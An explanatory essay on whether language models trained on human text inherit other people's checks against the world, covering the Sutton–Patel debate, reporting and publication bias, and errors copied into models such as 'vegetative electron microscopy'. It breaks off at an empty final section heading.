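# Human text as a record of other people's checks against the world

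## The dispute over whether text contains ground truth

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Early in its training, it learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, including books, news reports, scientific papers, manuals and forum arguments. During that time it cannot observe the world or run experiments, but many of the writers could, and some of what they wrote records what they saw, measured or had to correct. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what a system can learn from such writing alone. Some think it gets the results of those observations and measurements second-hand. Others think it learns how people talk rather than how things are.

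A *check* here means an observation, measurement, experiment or practical trial whose outcome could have shown a claim to be false. Weighing a sample against a standard weight is a check, and so is driving a loaded truck over a new bridge. Copying the sample's weight from yesterday's report is not a check, even if the report is accurate.

### Predicting the next word

Developers train a language model in stages, the first and longest of which is *pretraining*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it as learning knowledge about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in vast amounts of text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text.

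Suppose the text contains the sentence "Lead melts at 327 degrees Celsius", and the model has received the first three words. Early in training, it might give "327" a probability of 0.02 and spread the rest over "about", "a", "600" and thousands of others. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, "327". Here that is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. For each of the numbers inside the model (its *weights*), the procedure works out which small change would have lowered the penalty, and makes that change. If the model now gives "327" a probability of 0.03, the penalty falls to about 3.5. Training repeats this step a huge number of times on different sentences. The Stanford lecture slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* describe the process more simply as removing a word from a text, letting the model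 guess it, and adjusting the model when the guess is wrong.

Jurafsky and Martin list sentences and what a model could learn from each. It could learn that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers from a sentence that names all three before the word "flowers". It could learn a fact of literary history from "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". It could learn to associate professors only with male pronouns from repeated exposure to "The professor said that he". The same adjustment rule produces all of these lessons, but the last reflects writers' habits and doesn't indicate whether a given professor is a man.

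*Ground truth* is the actual state of affairs against which one can check a prediction or a claim. In next-token prediction, the ground truth is the source text, and the penalty measures how far the model's prediction is from it. But if a careless typist wrote "Lead melts at 372 degrees Celsius", the right next token in that document is "372", and training penalises the model for predicting the true figure, "327". Pretraining therefore checks the model against the world only to the extent that writers described the world correctly, and the dispute is over how far they did.

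### Sutton and Patel

The disagreement reached a wide audience in September 2025, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued for language models in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with one of their best-known critics. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, did much to found reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them.

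Patel began by suggesting that predicting trillions of tokens of internet text requires building a *world model*, an internal model for working out what would happen in a given situation. Sutton disagreed with nearly all of this. "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people," he said. He uses "world model" to mean something that lets its owner predict events, and he considers this a separate ability from predicting what a person would say about an event, which a language model can do.

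Sutton went further and denied that language models have any ground truth. He argued that a model gets no feedback in conversation on whether it said the right thing, because the set-up has no goal and so no definition of right. A reinforcement learner has such a definition in its reward, and a system that predicts an event has one in what then happens. Sutton concluded that language models can't have *prior knowledge*, the initial beliefs from which later learning starts, because a prior is a hint about the truth and they have no truth to hint at.

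Patel objected that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton answered that the model will reply to the question but will not be surprised when the user says something else, since nothing in it changes as a result. Patel asked whether next-token prediction didn't consist of exactly that, surprise followed by an update. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response.

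Both men have a point, but about different periods of a model's life. During pretraining, a wrong prediction changes the weights at every step. Once developers release the model, the weights ordinarily stay fixed. Sutton's last answer is slightly overstated, though. The next token in the results section of a chemistry paper records something that somebody observed. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page about the risks of AI, gives a related example in which a system has to predict what a physics professor knows of physics and how she will apply it in order to predict her recorded answer to a student. So predicting what a person would say can overlap with predicting what will happen, wherever the person reported what happened.

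Patel's own defence drew on Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how human groups accumulate skills. Nobody living in the Arctic can reason out how to hunt a seal from scratch, because it takes too many steps, including making the bait, finding the animal and processing the meat so that it poisons no one. The culture worked out the method over many generations, and young hunters learn it by imitating their elders, perhaps with small changes. On this account, imitation passes on the results of trials that the imitator never made.

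Sutton said he thought about it the same way, and added that this kind of learning is a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. This concedes that a learner can acquire by copying what others acquired by testing. The comparison with language models is still imperfect, because a model in pretraining copies descriptions of the method without trying it, while a young hunter who has copied the method goes out on the ice and either catches a seal or doesn't, so each generation tests the method again.

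In an October 2025 essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel restates Sutton's view sympathetically, including the remark that a model trained on the data from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. He accepts that learning what a human was likely to say is not learning from ground truth. But he thinks the important question is whether a model of human text helps a system learn from ground truth afterwards, and that it obviously does. Developers have used reinforcement learning to bring models to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to have them write working applications, both of which a grader can mark right or wrong. Patel argues that nobody could have done this starting from a blank system, and he compares the objection to telling someone to stop pasteurising milk because people will eventually drink it cold. He regards it as a matter of words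 whether the starting point is called a world model or just a model of humans.

This does answer Sutton's claim that a prior is impossible without ground truth. A system can form expectations from text under one kind of scoring, and researchers can later measure under another kind whether those expectations were any good. But the head start may also come from command of notation, familiarity with the layout of a proof and a habit of trying sensible steps, which would all speed up later training even if nobody had ever checked a factual claim in the corpus. Patel's examples also come from mathematics and programming, and Sutton had already set mathematics aside in the interview because working out the consequences of assumptions is unlike learning how the physical world behaves. The essay makes a good case that text is a useful place to start, but it leaves open whether text is useful because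 people had checked it against the world.

Sutton has kept his main position since. In *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he called for agents that learn from experience while in use, and said he wanted a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" at the start. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was more accommodating about priors, saying that existing knowledge and newly gained knowledge "should be friends", though in practice they have been enemies. He also said that the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people did a great deal of *post-training* (the stages that follow pretraining), made sure that the knowledge was correct, and then froze it.

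Under that explanation, credit goes to the human checkers who worked on the model after pretraining. Under the argument from inherited checks, people who checked things before writing about them deserve the same credit.

### The argument in four premises

Neither man set that argument out step by step, and doing so requires two more terms. A *text learner* is a model trained to predict human text, with no other contact with the world during training. An *unchecked claim* is a statement that someone wrote down or repeated without anyone having tested it.

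1. People check claims about the world.
2. The outcomes of those checks change what people write, and which writings they copy and keep.
3. A text learner can recover those effects from the text.
4. A text learner can give checked claims more weight than unchecked ones.

*Conclusion:* a text learner inherits verification that other people did.

In the lead example, chemists melted the metal and read a thermometer (premise 1). Handbooks printed 327 °C, an editor corrected a misprinted 372 in a proof, and later writers copied the handbooks (premise 2). The surplus of 327s is a *trace* of the original check, meaning an effect that the check still has on what texts say or how often they say it. Pretraining raises the probability of "327" after "Lead melts at" (premise 3). When someone asks the model a plain question about lead's melting point, it answers 327 because that figure carries traces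 of having passed a test (premise 4).

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Suppose a model continues a handbook page with "327" and continues the careless typist's page, which it recognises from the style, with "372". It predicts text perfectly and has recovered every effect that chemistry had on the written record, but it has not ranked either number above the other. Premise 3 holds for this model, and whether premise 4 does depends on what the model answers when the question comes without a page.

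Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, defend something close to the first three premises in mathematical form. They start from a signalling game in which a sender encodes an observation in a message and succeeds to the extent that a receiver can reconstruct the observation from the message alone. They then extend this to a society, where many people, each in bodily contact with the world, jointly encode what they have learned into a shared language, and a language model decodes it. The model therefore approximates a "collective world model" without any direct contact with the world. This account explains how language could carry so much information, though they cite conflicting evidence on how well models simulate events. It also does not address premise 4. A mistake that everyone shares would enter the collective model in the same way as a shared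 discovery.

Sutton's complaint about mimicry also has a scholarly version, which disputes premise 3. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models emulate the human model of the world, which is severely compressed, rather than the world itself. It cites an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, against roughly a billion bits per second of sensory input. A compressed record can still be true. "Lead melts at 327 degrees" is correct even though it omits almost everything a person would observe during an afternoon beside a furnace. But compression does lose detail, and *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) expects models derived from text to be stronger on abstract, relational and causal matters than on exact quantities or perceptual detail. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026), a survey, grants that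 predicting text can yield implicit knowledge of the world, but warns that this does not guarantee reliable predictions over long interactions or when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way. Sutton's distinction between predicting speech and predicting events therefore still largely holds for unfamiliar interventions.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, the philosopher Brett Reynolds (2026) calls an output *answerable* to some part of the world if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. Text-trained models can have what he calls derivative answerability, because mismatches that other people noticed and corrected still shape the models' output through training. This requires that the corrections were made against the facts in question and that their effects survive training.

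Reynolds's distinction also clarifies what Sutton's complaint about missing feedback applies to. Someone could accept all four premises and still point out that a model with fixed weights cannot register a mismatch that arises after training. For that it needs a *live check*, one that the system can make now and whose result can change what it says, such as running a program or consulting an instrument. Reynolds holds that inherited constraint never becomes a live check by itself. This matters little for facts that don't change, such as the melting point of lead, but it matters a lot for this morning's price of lead. Sutton's complaint therefore affects how useful the conclusion is, not whether the premises hold. This is consistent with his 2001 Verification Principle, which states that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself.

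### Two replies

One reply to the argument, aimed at premise 2, is that text also preserves many unchecked claims. Nobody disputes that checks change some of what people write, but for the argument to work, they must change enough that their traces stand out from those of other influences, such as salesmanship, fashion, loyalty and repetition. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, a dense body of which can leave patterns in text as lasting as those of a measurement literature. Writers do correct propaganda, sometimes very strictly, but to match the party line. A model trained on it would inherit the results of many corrections but no verification. Counting corrections is therefore not enough without knowing what standard each one was meant to meet.

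The other reply attacks premise 4, arguing that the learner cannot tell which claims were checked. It can grant that the record is full of the traces of real checks. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the reason most often cited: pretraining text carries no true-or-false labels, so the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. The handbook and the typist's slip both reach it as strings of tokens. The research paper behind the post bears on premise 3 instead. It shows that even error-free training text would lead a model to produce some errors, because of what the training rewards. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. These errors need not have come from an unchecked rumour, since the right title may have left too little trace in the text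 for the model to recover it.

The lack of labels weakens premise 4 less than it first appears to, and OpenAI's own post suggests why. Large models rarely misspell words, even though their training text contains many misspellings and nobody labels them. Correct spelling follows consistent patterns, which a model can learn without being told which spellings are correct. A pet's birthday, the post's contrasting example, follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorised it can only guess. Premise 4 is therefore true only to the extent that checked claims differ from unchecked ones in some regular way that a model can learn from the text.

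## How the result of a check gets into writing

Checks change the written record, as premise 2 claims, by several routes, and some preserve much more of the original check than others.

### Reports and corrections

The simplest way is for the person who made the check to report its result. A chemist heats ethanol at sea-level pressure, finds that it boils at 78 °C, and publishes that number. If she read the thermometer properly and reported the result honestly, her sentence depends on the ethanol, and she would have published 85 if it had boiled at 85 °C. If a second chemist repeats the measurement and also publishes 78, the two sentences agree because ethanol behaves the same way in both laboratories. A student who copies the number into an essay produces a third sentence that looks like the other two but agrees with them only because he copied it.

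An explicit correction leaves more evidence of a check in the text. Suppose the journal misprints the figure as 87 and prints the erratum "For 87 °C read 78 °C" in the next issue. This sentence contains both figures and marks one of them as wrong. It is a small exception to OpenAI's point about missing labels, since a writer put the label into the text. The editor who caught the misprint probably compared the printed page with the manuscript and did not test any ethanol, so the erratum is a check on the copying that protects the result of the earlier check on the ethanol.

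Corrections can also disappear from view. If an online encyclopedia wrongly gives a figure as 87, someone can change it to 78, and a model that trains on the current page gets the correct figure with no sign that it was ever changed.

### Claims that people stop repeating

Many checks change the written record mainly by removing something from it. In 1798 the geographer James Rennell drew a mountain range across West Africa, the Mountains of Kong, and other mapmakers copied it for most of the nineteenth century. In the late 1880s the French officer Louis-Gustave Binger travelled through the region and found no such range, and mapmakers began to leave it off. Few later maps include a note explaining why the mountains are gone.

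A schoolchild who copied a map of West Africa in 1950 would have benefited from Binger's journey without having heard of him, because the maps available to her were the ones people had kept printing. This is selection, and unlike correction, it doesn't require anyone to write down that a claim failed. It works only on claims that reached print, so it doesn't help with the many results that researchers never publish.

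### Instructions that have to work

Recipes, computer programs and sailing directions state few facts, but people test them whenever they use them. A baker whose recipe calls for too little water gets a crumbly dough, and next time she changes the quantity or uses another recipe. A programmer who leaves out a bracket gets an error message, usually before anyone else has seen the code. Sailing directions might tell a captain to keep a church tower in line with a white beacon to clear a rock, and if they name the wrong beacon, the ship may hit the rock. People recopy the versions that worked for them.

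A check tests a procedure as a whole, so wrong explanations and useless steps can survive with it. Searing meat improves its flavour but doesn't seal in the juices, as cookbooks have long claimed. Cooks keep searing because the results taste better, and the explanation has survived along with the step. Similarly, programs often contain lines that do nothing, because the program works as a whole. Someone who learns from such texts has good grounds for trusting the method but much weaker grounds for trusting the reasons given for it.

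### Patterns that nobody intended

Writers mention Lyon and Grenoble together more often than Lyon and Aberdeen. Lyon and Grenoble are about a hundred kilometres apart, so a single train journey, flood or firm can involve both. Hardly any of these writers meant to record a distance, but over millions of sentences, nearby cities tend to be named together more often, and researchers have tried to recover maps from such patterns.

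In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1968) uses a jungle path to illustrate how by-products of this kind arise. An animal breaks through the undergrowth to reach a drinking place, others find it easiest to use the same track, and the track widens with use. No animal planned the path, but a stranger could follow it to water. Popper thought that language arose in the same unplanned way.

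Most of these mentions don't count as checks under the definition used here, though, because a reporter who names two cities in one sentence puts no claim at risk. A haulage firm that advertises next-day delivery from Lyon to Grenoble does. The pattern therefore reflects people's contact with the world more than their tests of it. It can also have causes other than nearness. Paris and New York, for example, often appear together because of fashion and finance.

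### A whole society as the observer

Taniguchi and colleagues, who regard a language model as a decoder of many people's pooled experience, offer a single expression that covers all of these routes:

$$m \sim q\left(m \mid \{\{x_t^k\}_{t=1:T}, \{a_t^k\}_{t=1:T}\}_k\right)$$

Here $m$ is a sentence, $k$ is a person, and $t$ is a moment, running from 1 to the last moment $T$. At moment $t$, $x_t^k$ is what person $k$ sees, hears or feels, and $a_t^k$ is what they do. The inner braces contain one person's whole history of observations and actions, and the outer braces contain the histories of everyone in the society. The vertical bar means "given", and the sign $\sim$ means that the sentence on its left is drawn at random from $q$, a probability distribution over possible sentences.

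Each sentence is a sample from what people would be likely to write, given everything their whole society has gone through. If everyone who waded a certain river in spring lost their footing, "don't cross the ford in spring" becomes a likely sentence, even from a writer who never tried to cross. The paper calls a body of text a "fossil record" of this process.

A model in pretraining has no access to anything to the right of the bar. According to Taniguchi and colleagues, it learns to approximate $p(m)$, the overall probability of each sentence averaged over all the experiences that might lie behind it. Averaging loses information. Suppose a ford is shallow on 70 percent of the occasions people write about, and they write "you can wade across" 80 percent of the time when it is shallow and 10 percent of the time when it is deep. The sentence then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1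 = 0.59. The probability is also 0.59 if the ford is shallow only half the time and people write the sentence every time it is shallow and 18 percent of the time when it is deep. The frequency of the sentence alone therefore doesn't determine how often the ford is shallow.

Other sentences would help, such as complaints about wet shoulders. Even so, *Why We Need World Models for AGI* argues more generally that different states of the world can lead to the same words, so text alone does not fully determine the state behind it, and more text may not fully solve the problem. Taniguchi and colleagues claim only that a model reconstructs the relations among the things people have in mind, such as which resemble which, and not each person's experience.

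The sampling formula has no term for truth. The closest thing to a check appears in another quantity, the *collective free energy*, which on their theory a society reduces as its language develops:

$$F = D_{KL}\left[q(m \mid \{z_k\}) \,\|\, p(m)\right] + \sum_k \left( \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log p(x_k \mid z_k, a_k)\right] + D_{KL}\left[q(z_k \mid x_k, a_k) \,\|\, p(z_k \mid m, a_k)\right] \right)$$

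The new symbol $z_k$ is the internal state of person $k$, roughly her picture of the situation. $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over the states that $q$ makes likely. The first term is a penalty for departing from the messages that were probable to begin with. The sum over $k$ adds two more penalties for each person. One is for how badly her picture predicts what she observes, and the other is for how far the picture she forms from her own observations and actions departs from the one the shared message would lead her to expect.

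A failed check would increase that final term. If the message is that the ford is shallow, and she is standing in it up to her neck, the two pictures differ greatly and the term is large. Changing the message would reduce it.

Taniguchi and colleagues support this with a proof for a much smaller case, a naming game between two artificial agents. Both agents look at the same object and form an internal state. The speaker proposes a name, and the listener accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the name fits the listener's own perception. The listener updates what it has learned, and the two swap roles. Earlier work showed that this game is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method in statistics, so the collective free energy never rises on average. Taniguchi and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Okumura and colleagues, in which the game's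 acceptance rule predicted how often people accepted names proposed by a partner.

Everything beyond that is assumption. Taniguchi and colleagues call it an open question whether real conversation carries out this kind of inference, and they concede that direct evidence for the collective world model is limited. They propose treating each sentence as a sample from the society's experience, but give no measurement that would confirm this. In the game, the listener accepts or rejects a name only by its own perception, and both parties are looking at the object, whereas people also accept claims out of loyalty or deference, and most of the claims they accept are about things they have never seen.

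### Popper's libraries and Campbell's scouts

The idea that writing stores the results of trials is much older than language models. Popper divided reality into physical objects, states of mind, and a "third world" of objective contents of thought, made up of theories, problems, arguments and the contents of books and journals. To show that this third world matters, he described two imaginary catastrophes. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and forget how to use them, but they still have libraries and can learn from them. Civilisation recovers after much suffering. In the second, people lose the libraries too, and recovery takes many millennia.

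Popper concluded that knowledge in this sense doesn't need a knower. A table of logarithms printed by a computer contains it even if nobody ever opens the table. He described the growth of knowledge in four steps: a problem, a tentative theory, the elimination of errors by argument or experiment, and the new problems that follow. Writing matters to the third step because other people can attack a theory once it is written down. An animal may die of a false belief, but scientists, Popper wrote, try to let their false theories die in their stead.

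This supports premise 2 well, since the burnt libraries evidently held something that people had worked out by trial and could not quickly work out again. It is weaker support for what a text learner can do, because the survivors with libraries can also build a pump from a diagram, watch it leak, and go back to the book. Popper's third world contains false theories and refutations as well as true theories, so he did not regard a library as a store of truths.

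The psychologist Donald Campbell carried the idea further into biology. He coined the term *evolutionary epistemology* in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Evolutionary Epistemology*. He held that every real gain in knowledge comes from the same kind of process, one that produces variations, selects among them consistently, and preserves the ones selected. Many of these processes are *vicarious*, meaning they stand in for a slower or more dangerous one. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, gives the example of a blind man trying to leave an unfamiliar house. If he gropes along the walls, he may fall down the stairs. With a cane he still has to explore without knowing where the door is, but the cane bumps into things in his place.

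Language is the ninth of eleven levels in Campbell's hierarchy of such processes. Through it, he wrote, "the outcome of explorations can be relayed from scout to follower" when neither is at the place explored. His example was the honeybee, whose dance conveys the direction, distance and richness of a find and so saves other bees a great deal of flying. He added that the match between dance and flowers is not perfect. He also thought that each learner has to work out the meaning of a word by trial and error.

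In his last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), Campbell still counted the passing on of beliefs through language as a knowledge process. But the paper also gives the best reason for caution about selection in the written record. Campbell had noticed that the model of variation, selection and reproduction fitted his relatives' Appalachian churches as well as it fitted science. The model fits languages too, yet nobody would call Portuguese adapted to Portugal. He wrote that Romanian would do just as well there with a dozen or so extra words for cork gathering.

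A belief can therefore survive for reasons other than its truth. Campbell described beliefs as at best *co-selected* by the facts, alongside people's interests, the history of a subject and the medium that carries the belief. He compared this to a mosaic of a street, whose appearance depends partly on the street and partly on the size and colour of the available stones. He extended the comparison to written language, and thought that many of the pressures on what scientists publish and teach are unrelated to accuracy or work against it.

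### How far selection can get

A small calculation shows what selection can achieve, and how much hangs on Campbell's point. Take a collection of claims, half of them true. In each round, people check a fraction $c$ of the claims, chosen without regard to whether they are true, and drop each false claim they check with probability $d$. A false claim therefore survives a round with probability $1 - cd$. After $n$ rounds all the true claims remain, along with a fraction $(1 - cd)^n$ of the false ones, so the share of true claims is

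$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1 - cd)^n} = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - cd)^n}$$

Suppose that people check a fifth of the claims each round ($c = 0.2$) and drop half of the false ones they check ($d = 0.5$). One false claim in ten then disappears per round, and the true share rises from 0.5 to about 0.74 after 10 rounds and 0.96 after 30. These numbers are invented, but they show that fairly lax checking can remove most false claims if it continues. With no checking ($c = 0$), the share stays at 0.5.

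The result depends most on the assumption that true claims always survive. In practice, people botch tests and abandon correct claims. If they drop a checked true claim with probability $e$, the term $(1 - cd)^n$ becomes $\left(\frac{1 - cd}{1 - ce}\right)^n$. When $e$ equals $d$, the share of true claims stays at 0.5, however diligently people check. When $e$ is larger than $d$, it falls. This could happen when censors correct every text to match a party line. Swapping the values so that $d = 0.1$ and $e = 0.5$ leaves only 30 percent of the claims true after 10 rounds.

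The formula also requires that nobody adds new claims. Suppose there are 100 claims, 50 of them false, and people add 10 new ones after each round, half true and half false. With the original values of $c$ and $d$, people drop five false claims per round and add five more, so the number of false claims stays at 50. The share of true claims still rises, but only because true claims accumulate.

It also requires that every claim be equally open to checking. If nobody can ever check half of the claims, true and false alike, the share can't rise above two thirds.

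| Version of the model ($c = 0.2$, $d = 0.5$ unless stated) | True share after 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| No checking ($c = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People also drop a tenth of the true claims they check | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Ten new claims per round for every 100 at the start | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Every printing since the start, old and new | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The last row matters most for a model that learns from text. Each copy of a book adds to the training data, whereas Popper, in his later lecture *Three Worlds*, counted all editions with the same text as one object. Dropping a claim also doesn't remove it from books already printed. Suppose every claim still in use appears in print once at the start and once after each round. After 30 rounds, the newest handbook is 96 percent true, but only 76 percent of the statements in the whole library are true.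 A model that gives every page equal weight learns from the whole library, including its mistakes. To do as well as the newest handbook, it would have to learn which claims people had stopped making.

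## What the written record omits and what it keeps without checking

The calculations above began with claims that people had already put in writing. But people observe much that they never write down, and they repeat many things that nobody has tested. Both weaken premise 2, because a text learner can benefit from a check only if the outcome changed what somebody wrote.

### Facts too ordinary to mention

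People seldom say what their listeners already know. The philosopher Paul Grice made this a rule of conversation, the maxim of quantity, under which a speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. This habit produces what computer scientists call *reporting bias*, a gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often people write about things with how common those things are, using phrase counts that Google had compiled from about a trillion words of web text. Almost everyone has eyes and a spleen, but phrases like "my eyes" turned up about 390 times as often as phrases like "my spleen". "Murdered" was nearly four times as common as "breathed". People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as often as "lost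 the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006:

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes in the web text | Mentions per actual crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The figures in the last column are rough because the web text covers more than one year and more than one country. Per mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as about motorcycle crashes.

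Those reports could all be true, and a learner would still be wrong to treat the number of mentions as a measure of how common something is. Gordon and Van Durme recall that Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that period were famous.

Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, found the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the reverse claim 126 times, so in this case the true claim was the more frequent one. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of its claims, however, judges rated those it had found at least twice above those it had found once, but further repetition made little difference. This fits the idea that a second mention helps to rule out an error by the program or a single odd writer, while a hundredth may add little.

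Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, compared how books describe the colours of objects with ratings collected directly from people. They asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then counted the colour words in front of those objects' names in Google's collection of digitised books. "Green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour in front of an object's name about 6 percent of the time if the object had one typical colour, like a carrot, and about 20 percent of the time if it could be any colour, like a car.

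Next, the researchers gave language models sentences with a blank at the end, such as "Most apples are", and recorded which colours the models predicted. The best of three families of text-only models predicted the usual colour for about 43 percent of the single-colour objects, even though the researchers kept each model's best result from several wordings of the question. The predictions matched the text more closely than they matched the workers' ratings. Models that had also trained on images did better but still showed some of the bias. All of the text-only models date from around 2019 and are very small by current standards, so these results are better evidence about what people write than about what current models have learned.

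Unstated facts can still affect a text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is only worth writing because dropped glasses usually break. "Green banana" is a similar clue, since a writer who mentions the colour probably thinks it unusual. Reporting bias is therefore a serious problem for a learner that counts statements, but less so for one that can work out why people made them.

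### Experiments that nobody hears about

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) defines *publication bias* as statistically significant results being more likely to be published than insignificant ones when the research is equally good. This bias is hard to measure because it requires counting unpublished studies. The three researchers could count them by using TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass a strict review, and that keeps a list of every experiment it has run.

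Franco and colleagues report that, of the 221 studies they examined, those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, where the expected effect did not show up, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. About 60 percent of the strong results were published, compared with 20 percent of the null ones, according to *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors. Many of the missing results were therefore never written up, so no editor had a chance to reject them.

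When only positive results are published, the written record can be unanimous and wrong. Suppose 100 teams each test whether a herbal tea improves memory, and it doesn't. If their statistical test gives a false positive one time in 20, on average 5 teams will get a positive result by chance and 95 will find no effect. If only those 5 publish, every paper on the subject will report that the tea works, even though all 100 teams made a real check and nobody lied or miscounted.

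This depends on almost none of the 95 teams publishing. If more than about one in 19 published, null results would outnumber positive ones. At the publication rates in the TESS studies, 19 null papers and 3 positive ones would appear, and someone who found all 22 would reach the right conclusion. But TESS had already vetted its studies for quality, and other fields may publish null results more or less often.

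Even the five positive papers contain a clue that the tea is useless. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. Since the tea has no effect, the five p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so on average only one would be below 0.01. If the tea worked and each study had a four in five chance of detecting the effect, about seven in ten positive results would have p-values below 0.01. A statistician could notice the difference, though five papers are too few for much confidence.

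It is rare for 100 teams to test the same idea, and publishing only positive results has a different effect when they don't. Suppose 1,000 ideas, 100 of them right, are each tested once by a study that detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and reports a false one 5 percent of the time. The studies produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If only these positive results are published, 36 percent of the published findings are wrong, and no other paper contradicts them because nobody else has studied the question.

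If other teams repeated all 125 published studies with the same methods, about 64 of the true findings and 2 of the false ones would come up positive again, a replication rate of 53 percent. About 59 would fail, including 16 true findings that failed by chance. A failed replication is therefore a reason to doubt a finding but not proof that it is false, and a learner that discarded every such finding would lose some true ones. These numbers are invented, but when the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated published experiments in 2015, many of the original results failed to appear again.

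### Errors that spread by copying

A claim can also become common because people copy it without checking it. Gordon and Van Durme observe that repeatedly reading that Barack Obama was born in Kenya does not make the claim reliable.

People have copied at least one phrase that no one meant to write, "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s, where a faulty scan joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. It reappeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique for taking highly magnified pictures. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained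 the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers and checked how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the researchers consider Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, its most likely source. The test shows that the models had learned that the phrase occurs in such papers. As with the careless typist's page about lead, it doesn't show how they would answer a direct question, such as a biologist asking how to photograph a cell.

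People eventually checked the phrase, with mixed results. *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, an article on Retraction Watch, a site that covers withdrawn research, reports that a Russian chemist flagged it in 2022 under a pseudonym. Springer Nature retracted one paper that contained it, citing several concerns, and the publisher MDPI changed it to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third paper as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. It later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues.

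A Swedish medical researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, went further and invented a disease. "Bixonimania" was supposedly an eye condition caused by looking at screens. Early in 2024, her team published two blog posts and two *preprints*, which are papers that authors put online before peer review. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was blaming it on too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Even when Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, a chatbot would sometimes suggest bixonimania after ordinary causes such as allergies and conjunctivitis, she says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

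The papers contained several warnings that they were fake. The lead author's name meant roughly "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper included a statement that it was entirely made up. Researchers still cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible.

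The experiment doesn't show how the claim got into the answers. She had Common Crawl in mind, but only a few months passed between the first posts and the reported answers. Some chatbots also search the web before they reply, so search may be the better explanation. Researchers can separate the effect of training from that of search by planting medical falsehoods directly in training text. Her experiment shows that a few documents can be enough for a chatbot to describe an invented disease as real.

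### Text that machines write

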